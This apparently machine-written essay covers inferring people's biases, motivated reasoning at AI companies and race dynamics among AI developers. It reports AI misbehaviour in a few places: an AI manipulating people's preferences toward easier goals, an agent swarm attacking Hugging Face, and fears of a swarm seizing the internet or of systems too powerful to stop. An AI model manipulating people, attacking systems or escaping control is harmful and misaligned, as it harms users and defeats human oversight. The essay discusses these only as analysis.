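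Shah and colleagues tried to learn the errors from data instead. They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around a grid, some short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. An AI inferred each agent's goals from its movements and planned a route to achieve them. The table shows how much of the maximum reward these routes earned on average.

| What the AI assumed about the agent's choices | Share of maximum reward |
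| --- | --- |
| They are perfect | 67% |
| They are good, with random noise | 80% |
| It can learn how the agent chooses from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| They are close to perfect, and it can learn the differences | 86% |
| It can learn how the agent chooses with no such starting point | 3% |

Learning worked only when the AI was given some of the agent's goals or started by assuming that the agent chose well. Both successful methods also assumed that the agent chose in the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption for people. The learned models were also imprecise. When the agent chose perfectly, an exact model of perfect choice earned 98% of the maximum reward, while the learned models earned about 87%. But the model of perfect choice earned only 9% when the agent's choices were noisy.

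An imperfect model of people's errors can still be useful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of how people choose led to large errors in inferring their goals, and a less wrong model led to smaller ones. The AI judge that reduced the weight of biased comparisons in RLHF benefited from such knowledge because the researchers gave it labelled examples of each bias.

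#### Running a test

An AI could also change the situation and see how the person reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this is necessary. Suppose a tool works 80% of the time, but its user notices only half of the successes. They will use it exactly as an unbiased person would use a tool that works 40% of the time, so an AI that sees only their choices can't tell whether the user is biased or the tool works less often.

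Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, is easier to expose. If the tool starts failing every time, an unbiased user will give up on it, while a user who explains away each failure will carry on. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell the two apart reliably. The test doesn't help with the user who misses half of the successes. It also assumes that the user wants the tool to work, so someone who kept using it because they enjoyed it would look biased. Biechy and colleagues also think that an AI should never fabricate outcomes for real users.

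#### Looking inside

Two people who behave identically may reach their decisions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But this works only if a variable named "probability of winning" really represents that, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

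### Three hard cases

People who call a preference biased usually rely on one of three standards: whether it is consistent with the holder's other preferences, whether the holder would reject it on reflection, or whether it violates some outside norm. The same preference can be biased by one standard and not by another.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit, one step after that, is worth 30. For a person who values a reward *t* steps away at 1/(1 + *t*) of its full value, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

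Another person halves the value of a reward for each step of delay. At the start, they value the plan at −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5, so they never join. This is exponential discounting, and Skalse and Abate note that it is the only kind that never leads to such reversals. So only the first person is inconsistent, although neither exercises. That inconsistency suggests a mistake, but we can't tell from it whether the mistake was buying the membership or going home.

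Impatience is only one possible explanation even for the second person's behavior. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), we can't infer someone's goals, beliefs and how much they discount the future all at once from their choices without further assumptions. A person who never joins a gym may be impatient, dislike exercise or doubt that it works.

**Scope insensitivity.** Suppose someone would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds from an oil spill and the same to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. If the person cares about each bird, they probably haven't taken in the numbers. But if they set aside $80 a year for wildlife, or just want to do their share, they may have made no mistake. Gigerenzer's warning about seeing biases where there are none applies to this second case.

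Even if every bird matters equally, we still don't know how much the person should pay. If $80 is right for 2,000 birds, they should pay $8,000 for 200,000, but if $80 is right for 200,000, they should pay 80 cents for 2,000.

**Favouring one's family.** A parent who spends $5,000 on their child's teeth could have used the money to help strangers in much greater need. Most such parents are consistent and would stand by the choice on reflection. The choice is a mistake under the norm that everyone's welfare counts equally, but not under the norm that parents owe their own children special care. An official who gives a public contract to a cousin may be just as consistent and also stand by the choice, but anti-corruption rules commonly forbid it.

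The table shows what an AI would do in each case if it applied only one standard.

| Case | Inconsistency | The person's reflective verdict | An outside norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving the gym | Point out the reversal, without knowing which choice to correct | Help with whichever plan the person endorses on reflection | Encourage exercise, if the norm is health |
| Paying the same for more birds | Step in only if the payments conflict with something else the person accepts | Show both offers together and accept the revised answers | Make payments proportional to birds, if the norm is equal value for each |
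| Paying for one's own child | Leave it alone | Leave it alone if the parent stands by it | Redirect the money under an impartial norm, or leave it alone under a norm of parental duty |

### Choosing a standard

Checking for inconsistency requires the fewest assumptions about what is good, but it is more useful for flagging possible biases than for confirming them. It also misses errors that people make consistently, such as always underestimating how long a paper will take.

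Asking what a person endorses on reflection gives more guidance and leaves the decision with them, but the answer depends on when they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) judges a course of events by the person's preferences at a chosen end date, and a different date could give a different result. An AI could also do well by this standard by changing the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI trying to satisfy someone's goals may have an incentive to push them towards goals that are easier to satisfy. The experts who adopted an agent's arguments as their own, and rarely mentioned the agent, might well have endorsed their choices on reflection.

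An outside norm is harder for an AI to manipulate in this way, but someone has to choose it. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper on whether to align AI with people's preferences, proposes that AI meet a fixed minimum of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's differing values above that. A fixed minimum seems right for factual accuracy, because an AI can tell a reviewer that the code confuses pounds with kilograms without knowing what the reviewer values. Lawfulness is more contentious, because laws differ and some are unjust.

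It makes sense to judge overseers' factual beliefs by accuracy and their values by what they endorse after reflection, and to treat inconsistency as a reason to ask them. In the hospital, an AI could check patients' records to see how many of the dismissed warnings were about doses that did harm. It could then show the pharmacists the result and ask how many unnecessary warnings they would accept to catch one more dangerous dose. Their answer would still depend partly on how the AI presented the figures.

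## Motivated reasoning and misjudged risk among AI developers

Showing the hospital's pharmacists which dismissed warnings mattered would help if they are open to persuasion. But someone who has promised the wards a working system by spring might find reasons to doubt the same figures. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for reasoning that is biased towards what the person wants to be true. The companies that train AI models have much more at stake than a hospital does, and they make most of the decisions about when a model is safe enough to release.

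### Wanting an answer to be true

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) proposed that motives affect how people search their memory, form beliefs and weigh evidence. People who want to be accurate use the methods that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the methods most likely to produce it. Even then, they need a justification that seems reasonable, so they can't believe whatever they like.

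Suppose a manager at an AI company wants to release a model and thinks there is a 10% chance it is unsafe. Three safety tests then go badly and one goes well. A bad result is three times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, and a good result is three times as likely from a safe model. Someone who counted all four results properly would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 50%. But the manager finds something wrong with each bad test, treats each bad result as only 1.2 times as likely from an unsafe model, and accepts the good result in full. The manager's estimate falls to 6%, lower than before the testing began. Each objection may have been reasonable on its own, but the manager made the mistake of looking for flaws only in the unwelcome tests.

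Confirmation bias can produce the same pattern, but it favours what people already believe, whether or not they want it to be true. A researcher convinced that AI will cause a disaster may explain away reassuring results while hoping to be wrong. Ordinary optimism doesn't require a stake in the outcome either, since a manager who has only seen launches go well may expect the next one to go well too. A manager who privately thinks the model is unsafe but tells the board otherwise is lying rather than misjudging the risk.

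Optimism, motivated reasoning and lying need different remedies. An optimistic manager may reconsider after reading about launches that went wrong. More information helps less with a manager engaged in motivated reasoning, who can find fault with that evidence too. It should help if the manager agrees before the tests which results would stop the release, because it is harder to justify dismissing a test one has already approved. None of this would work on a manager who is lying, so the board would need internal documents or a whistleblower.

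Expertise does not reliably protect people from motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the law professor Dan Kahan says that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to it, and warns that people may notice it only in those who disagree with them.

### Biases that researchers expected

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) applied research on bias to global catastrophes before today's leading AI companies existed. Yudkowsky began by observing that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, which makes honest error an important danger.

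One such error comes from judging risks by the examples that come to mind. Yudkowsky cites a study in which people's errors in estimating how often various causes of death occur correlated strongly with selective reporting of deaths in two newspapers (0.85 and 0.89). People on flood plains also turn down heavily subsidised insurance, and seem to assume that no flood will be worse than the worst recent one. AI developers could make the same assumption about the worst AI incident so far.

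Yudkowsky thought that people reason differently about extinction than about smaller disasters, in a way that goes beyond ordinary scope insensitivity. Some people who would never hurt a child respond to the idea of human extinction by wondering whether humanity deserves to survive.

Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases that might affect AI developers for *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 research agenda he wrote with David Krueger. He left the list out because a prospective co-author worried that AI researchers wouldn't know the psychology, but he published it some years later. The list concerns developers who fail to notice that a system has become too powerful to stop, or who overestimate how compatible its aims are with human survival.

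| Bias | How it might mislead a developer | Evidence that Critch cites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion of control | Expecting to stay in charge of a system that nobody can control | A meta-analysis of 53 experiments |
| Escalation of commitment | Persisting with a powerful but unsafe design after years of work on it | Two reviews, and a study of software projects across cultures |
| Mere exposure | Coming to like a model through daily contact, and so trusting it | A meta-analysis of 208 experiments |
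| Optimism bias | Believing that other companies' models are the dangerous ones | Two meta-analyses and a brain study |
| Scope insensitivity | Responding to a risk to billions much as to a risk to thousands | Several studies of what people would pay for public goods |

Critch chose biases that had held up while many other psychology experiments were failing to replicate. That is a reason to trust them, but the meta-analyses supporting them date from 1989 to 2007, and pooling published experiments exaggerates an effect if journals rejected studies that didn't find it. One of the two meta-analyses on optimism instead examines whether people who feel at risk get vaccinated.

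Optimism bias is also harder to demonstrate than it may seem. Suppose one AI company in ten has a 20% chance of a serious accident and the other nine have a 5% chance each. The average is 6.5%, so those nine would be right to think themselves safer than average. None of the experiments on Critch's list tested people deciding whether to release an AI model, so we can't use them to estimate how much these biases distort such decisions.

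### Who misjudged AI progress

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though their six-month predictions would have been fairly accurate if read as six to 18 months.

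| Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours | It did so in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
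| Over 1,000 AI researchers, median answer in December 2024: AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | It seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

Todd's own errors look like honest mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often forecast results halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underrated small gains on difficult tests, where going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

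Todd had argued publicly that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had a reason to welcome this result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a less flattering scorecard for AI's promoters. It lists five well-known predictions whose deadlines had passed by August 2026. Four missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the most publicized predictions, and it counts one that comes true late as a miss. Both scorecards suggest that company leaders tend to predict advances in AI too early.

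That is the direction we would expect from people who need to impress investors. Yet their forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who had much less to gain. Perhaps what they learned from working with unreleased models outweighed the bias from their interests. The forecasts were also about AI's capabilities, and a leader could predict those correctly while badly underestimating the danger.

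Forecasts of danger are much harder to score. If one person puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 10% and another puts it at 1%, a year without a catastrophe favours the second person by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Ten such years, with the same estimates each year, would favour the second person by a factor of only about 2.6.

### Feeling faster

People can also misjudge how much AI is currently helping them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly deciding which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. METR (2026) reports that they actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

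The developers may not have *wanted* to believe that AI had helped. They may have found the work less tiring and assumed it was quicker. Outside forecasters who hadn't worked with the tools in the trial were also far too optimistic about the speed-up, according to a comment from the research team that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and these were presumably the tasks where it helped most. There is still good reason to be wary of self-reports, since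 developers' impressions in the first trial differed from METR's measurements by about 40 percentage points.

In a survey published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's staff reported the smallest change of any group, possibly because they remembered the earlier trial. If so, learning about the bias affected their answers, though it may have made them too cautious.

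None of these results links people's beliefs about AI risk to their shares or careers. Comparing employees with outsiders wouldn't show whether these interests influence beliefs, because people who think the danger is small are more willing to take a job at an AI company. A better study would ask the same people to estimate the risk before and after they gained or lost a large stake.

### Anthropic's case for building what it fears

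Critics have accused Anthropic of this kind of reasoning. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet races to build it first. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 signatories and reports that the share sale raised over $81 billion. Money on that scale could motivate such reasoning.

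The critics make two accusations. One is that the company uses safety as a brand, which suggests that it knows better than it says. The other is motivated reasoning, which could be true of people who are entirely sincere. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, describing a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety research needs the most capable models. Some serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how safety changes as models grow. If large models are dangerous, experiments on them may be the only way to prove it. Anthropic admits in the essay that this research could also speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

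Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. In October 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a further reason in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei says that Anthropic wants to start a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that this works far better from the frontier.

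The 2023 essay raises the possibility that its writers are "biased by our work on AI development", but this refers to their expectation of rapid progress, which has since proved correct. In *Anthropic*, a published note on the essay, Andy Matuschak objects that it never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face pressure to go faster.

### Sound or merely convenient?

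The main defence from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is that the company has repeatedly made sacrifices for safety. His examples include strict biological safeguards, support for a California AI safety law and for chip export controls, and a delay to one of its models. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, agrees that these choices involved sacrifices.

These sacrifices are good evidence against cynicism, since a company that was only pretending would avoid most of them. They are much weaker evidence about motivated reasoning. People who sincerely overrate their own company's importance would make the same sacrifices, because each sacrifice leaves the company at the frontier. A decision that put the company's place at the frontier at risk would be better evidence.

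Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This apparent admission against the company's own interest is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies also disclose risks to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors.

In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit to building models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Amodei says the company needed flexibility. The change might have been a reasonable response to how rivals had behaved, or the promise might have become inconvenient just as it began to matter. An outsider trying to tell which would want to know what Anthropic had said in advance would change its mind, what reasons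 it wrote down before it changed the policy, and whether it had looked as hard for reasons to keep it. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't settle the question either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes it to mean that the company won't slow down alone and will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

Anthropic's leaders sometimes change their position in response to evidence. In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the transparency laws and chip controls the company had supported "are not enough", partly because of the cybersecurity risks it had found in its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. But someone can favour stricter laws for everyone without ever doubting that their own company should be ahead of its competitors.

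The "race to the top" is at least partly testable. If it works, rivals should adopt Anthropic's safety practices sooner than they otherwise would, and this should outweigh any pressure its models put on them to release their own faster. Someone could compare when companies adopted each practice and released each model. But it is hard to know what those companies would have done if Anthropic had stayed behind the frontier or had never existed. Matuschak complained that the 2023 essay didn't discuss at all how other companies would respond.

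### The critics have motives too

Some of the statement's signatories, including Igor Babuschkin of River AI and Guillaume Verdon of Extropic, run other AI companies and might want a competitor weakened. Safety organisations get more attention and money when people think the danger is high. Steven Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers consider Anthropic the company most likely to kill everyone. David Krueger also signed, and people who know the psychology of bias can still be biased.

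Analysts and policymakers may err in opposite directions. Woocher (2008) reviewed the psychology of early warning and concluded that analysts who issue warnings will tend to overestimate risks, while policymakers will tend to resist preventive action, preferring the chance of a larger loss later to a certain loss now.

The statement is no clearer than Anthropic about what would change its supporters' minds, since it doesn't describe what the company would have to do to count as safe. Most people also gave up little by signing it. Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic in September over the risk of human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, but, as with Anthropic's sacrifices, it doesn't show that he is right.

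The signatories include campaigners for a pause in AI development and people who want AI built as fast as possible. This range gives what they signed some weight, because a single motive is unlikely to explain all of them. But they may have signed for quite different reasons, with some objecting to the AI race and others to Anthropic's lobbying for regulation.

Knowing someone's motives helps us judge how much to trust their word. Suppose a company would defend its place at the frontier 95% of the time if the strategy were sound and 90% of the time if it weren't. Its defence should raise the odds that the strategy is sound by a factor of only 1.06. An adviser with no stake, who would endorse a sound strategy 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time, would raise them by a factor of 4. The company's endorsement is therefore very weak evidence for the strategy, but it isn't evidence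 against it, and anyone can still check the argument and the facts it relies on. Similarly, Calvin's motives didn't affect whether his criticisms of Anthropic were right. Some concerned particular acts, such as a letter to Congress that the company later walked back, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled some of these better.

The argument that safety researchers need frontier models seems fairly strong, whoever makes it. But researchers could have access to those models without their employer selling them or trying to lead the race. The case for doing those things depends more on the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless, which is harder to assess from inside a company that is helping to build it. Each developer that acts on this claim also makes it more likely to be true.

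## Why AI developers and states fail to coordinate

AI companies might not be cautious even if their judgement were perfect. Suppose each developer knew exactly how likely its next model was to cause a disaster, and nobody's shares or career affected the estimate. A company that slowed down would bear all the losses from the delay, but the lower risk would benefit everyone, including rivals that hadn't slowed. So they might all keep racing even if each wished that everyone would stop.

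### Two games that look alike

Suppose two companies must each choose between slowing down for a year of safety work and racing ahead. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. Both payoffs account for the risk of a disaster.

| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A races | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

The two sides are in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, as were the coding-agent companies that skipped their tests. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 4 each instead of the 8 each they would get if neither raced.

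Now suppose racing alone is worth only 6, perhaps because the leading company would fear losing control of a model it hadn't had time to test.

| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows | 8, 8 | 2, 6 |
| A races | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Racing is still the better choice if the other company races (4 against 2), but slowing is better if the other company slows (8 against 6). This is an assurance game. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 2 + 6*p* to A and racing is worth 4 + 2*p*, so A should slow when *p* is above one half. Two companies that distrust each other will therefore race until each thinks the other will probably slow.

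Good evidence about the rival's plans therefore solves the assurance game, because neither company gains by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, that evidence doesn't help on its own, because a company that is certain its rival will slow can still earn 10 by racing. The payoffs also have to change. A fine of 3 units for racing would be enough, as would extra customers and staff worth 3 units to a company that slows.

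Inspection can also work in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that B would catch A in time and start racing too. If B catches A with probability *q*, racing in secret is worth 10(1 − *q*) + 4*q* to A, which is less than 8 when *q* is above one third. States depend on inspection more than companies do, because a government can fine a company but no authority can reliably fine the United States or China.

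People often mix up the names of the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says the AI companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That sounds more like the assurance game, unless the company asking for assurance would itself take advantage once the other had given it.

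### A race that nobody misjudges

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analyzed how far competition might erode safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only one can win.

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*. A larger *μ* makes differences in capability matter more.
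- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 to 1.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

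The level of safety the teams choose depends on what they know. The table gives the level that no team would want to change, given the others' choices, and the resulting risk of disaster when *μ* is 2. Safety is capped at 1 where the formula gives a higher value.

| What each team knows | Safety chosen | Risk with 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
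| Nobody's capability, not even its own | *μ* / (*ne*) | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)) | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | Leader chooses Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

The last formula comes from comparing the runner-up's two options. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can just overtake it with safety *s* − Δ, which is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up does better by overtaking when *s* is above Δ / *e*, so a leader that chose more safety than this would lose the race. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

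A team working alone would choose complete safety, so all the risk in the table comes from competition. Every team in the model knows exactly what risk it is running. Adding teams raises the danger mainly by shrinking the leader's average lead, which, when *μ* is 2, is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

Information can also raise the risk. Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities can both choose complete safety, because slightly better odds of winning wouldn't make up for the added danger of cutting safety a little. If they then discover that they are almost equally capable, either can win by cutting safety slightly. The other can respond in the same way, and they keep cutting until little safety is left.

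Neither effect always holds. If *μ* and *e* are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when each of two teams knows only its own capability, but 67% when both capabilities are public. Adding a third team can also lower the risk slightly when enmity is very low, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions.

The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release one system after another and share the market. It also assumes that safety always slows development, although some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Because the teams in the model can't make agreements or inspect each other, it shows what happens without coordination but not whether coordination would work.

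### One mistake among ten

Companies could fail to coordinate even if they wanted the same thing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider several well-meaning actors who each judge independently whether a step is good, when any one of them can take it and it would affect everybody. In one of their examples, scientists who have accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV must decide whether to publish what they know. If one of them publishes, the information becomes public even if all the others decide against it.

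Suppose a step would be harmful, and each of *n* actors independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe and taking it. The probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Number of actors | Each errs 1% of the time | 5% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% |

If ten actors each decide independently and are right 95% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one takes the harmful step. When this risk is small, it is roughly the number of actors multiplied by each one's error rate, so individual bias and the number of developers amplify each other's effect. If pressure to launch raises each actor's error rate from 5% to 10%, the chance that someone acts rises from 40% to 65%. Halving the number of actors to five would bring it back down to about 41%.

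The two failures can also make each other worse. Once one developer has wrongly released a dangerous kind of model, the others gain less by holding back, so a single mistake could start a race.

Ten is a realistic number of developers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies with safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, although not all of them are close to the frontier.

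Requiring two of the ten actors to judge the step safe would cut the risk from 40% to about 9%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a weaker rule that needs no formal vote: people who are alone in favour of a step should take the others' restraint as evidence against it.

Their calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. AI developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they will tend to be wrong together. If all ten always made the same mistake, the risk would be 5%, the same as for one company, but none of them would be a useful check on the others. Requiring agreement can also block good steps. If any of ten actors could veto a step, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly doing so, a good step would fail 40% of the time. Someone who publishes a warning against colleagues' wishes is also acting unilaterally, and may be right.

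### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy for handling catastrophic risks. In it, the company said it would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of capability before the safeguards for that level were ready. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Williams and Freund report that the company's main justification was a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused and others didn't, less careful developers would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

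Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not clearly shown that the risk was high. US politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might be unable to provide some safeguards, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

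The original promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund explain that a footnote in the policy's second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Both the old policy and the new one therefore depend on what rivals do. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and would relax them if rivals didn't match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

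In an assurance game, that change could determine the outcome. Companies can keep a payoff of 8 each if they start by slowing down and race only after a rival does, but they will stay at 4 if each waits for another to slow first.

There is still a good argument for the new version. Under the old one, reaching a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first, but came to think honest commitments are better than ones a company won't keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also promised to try to match any rival's better safeguards if the cost was similar.

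Williams and Freund remain worried that Anthropic largely assesses its own work and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. A pause would have credibly signaled that the company thought the danger was serious. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable while going ahead with the launch won't get the same reaction.

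### From a petition to a six-week delay

Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would back a pause in frontier AI development, but only if several leading developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* lists three requirements, none of which existed: a way for companies to confirm that rivals had really stopped, an agreed threshold for when development is too fast, and a body with the authority to call a pause. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

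A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow alone. It doesn't ask the signatories' employers to slow down. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have a lot of influence over how fast their companies move. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game, where each party needs to know that the others are worried, and that the others know it is worried too.

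On 12 September, the four largest AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The immediate cause was Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

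The essay proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this whatever others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
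3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The step on inspection was therefore the only one Anthropic could take alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles to the other steps as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump, whose administration doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China.

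Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that Washington was considering giving it legal force. Basu (2026) criticises the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summing them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is between the US president and American companies, so it can't reassure the United States or China about the other.

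Anthropic has gone further on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says it used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later models, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

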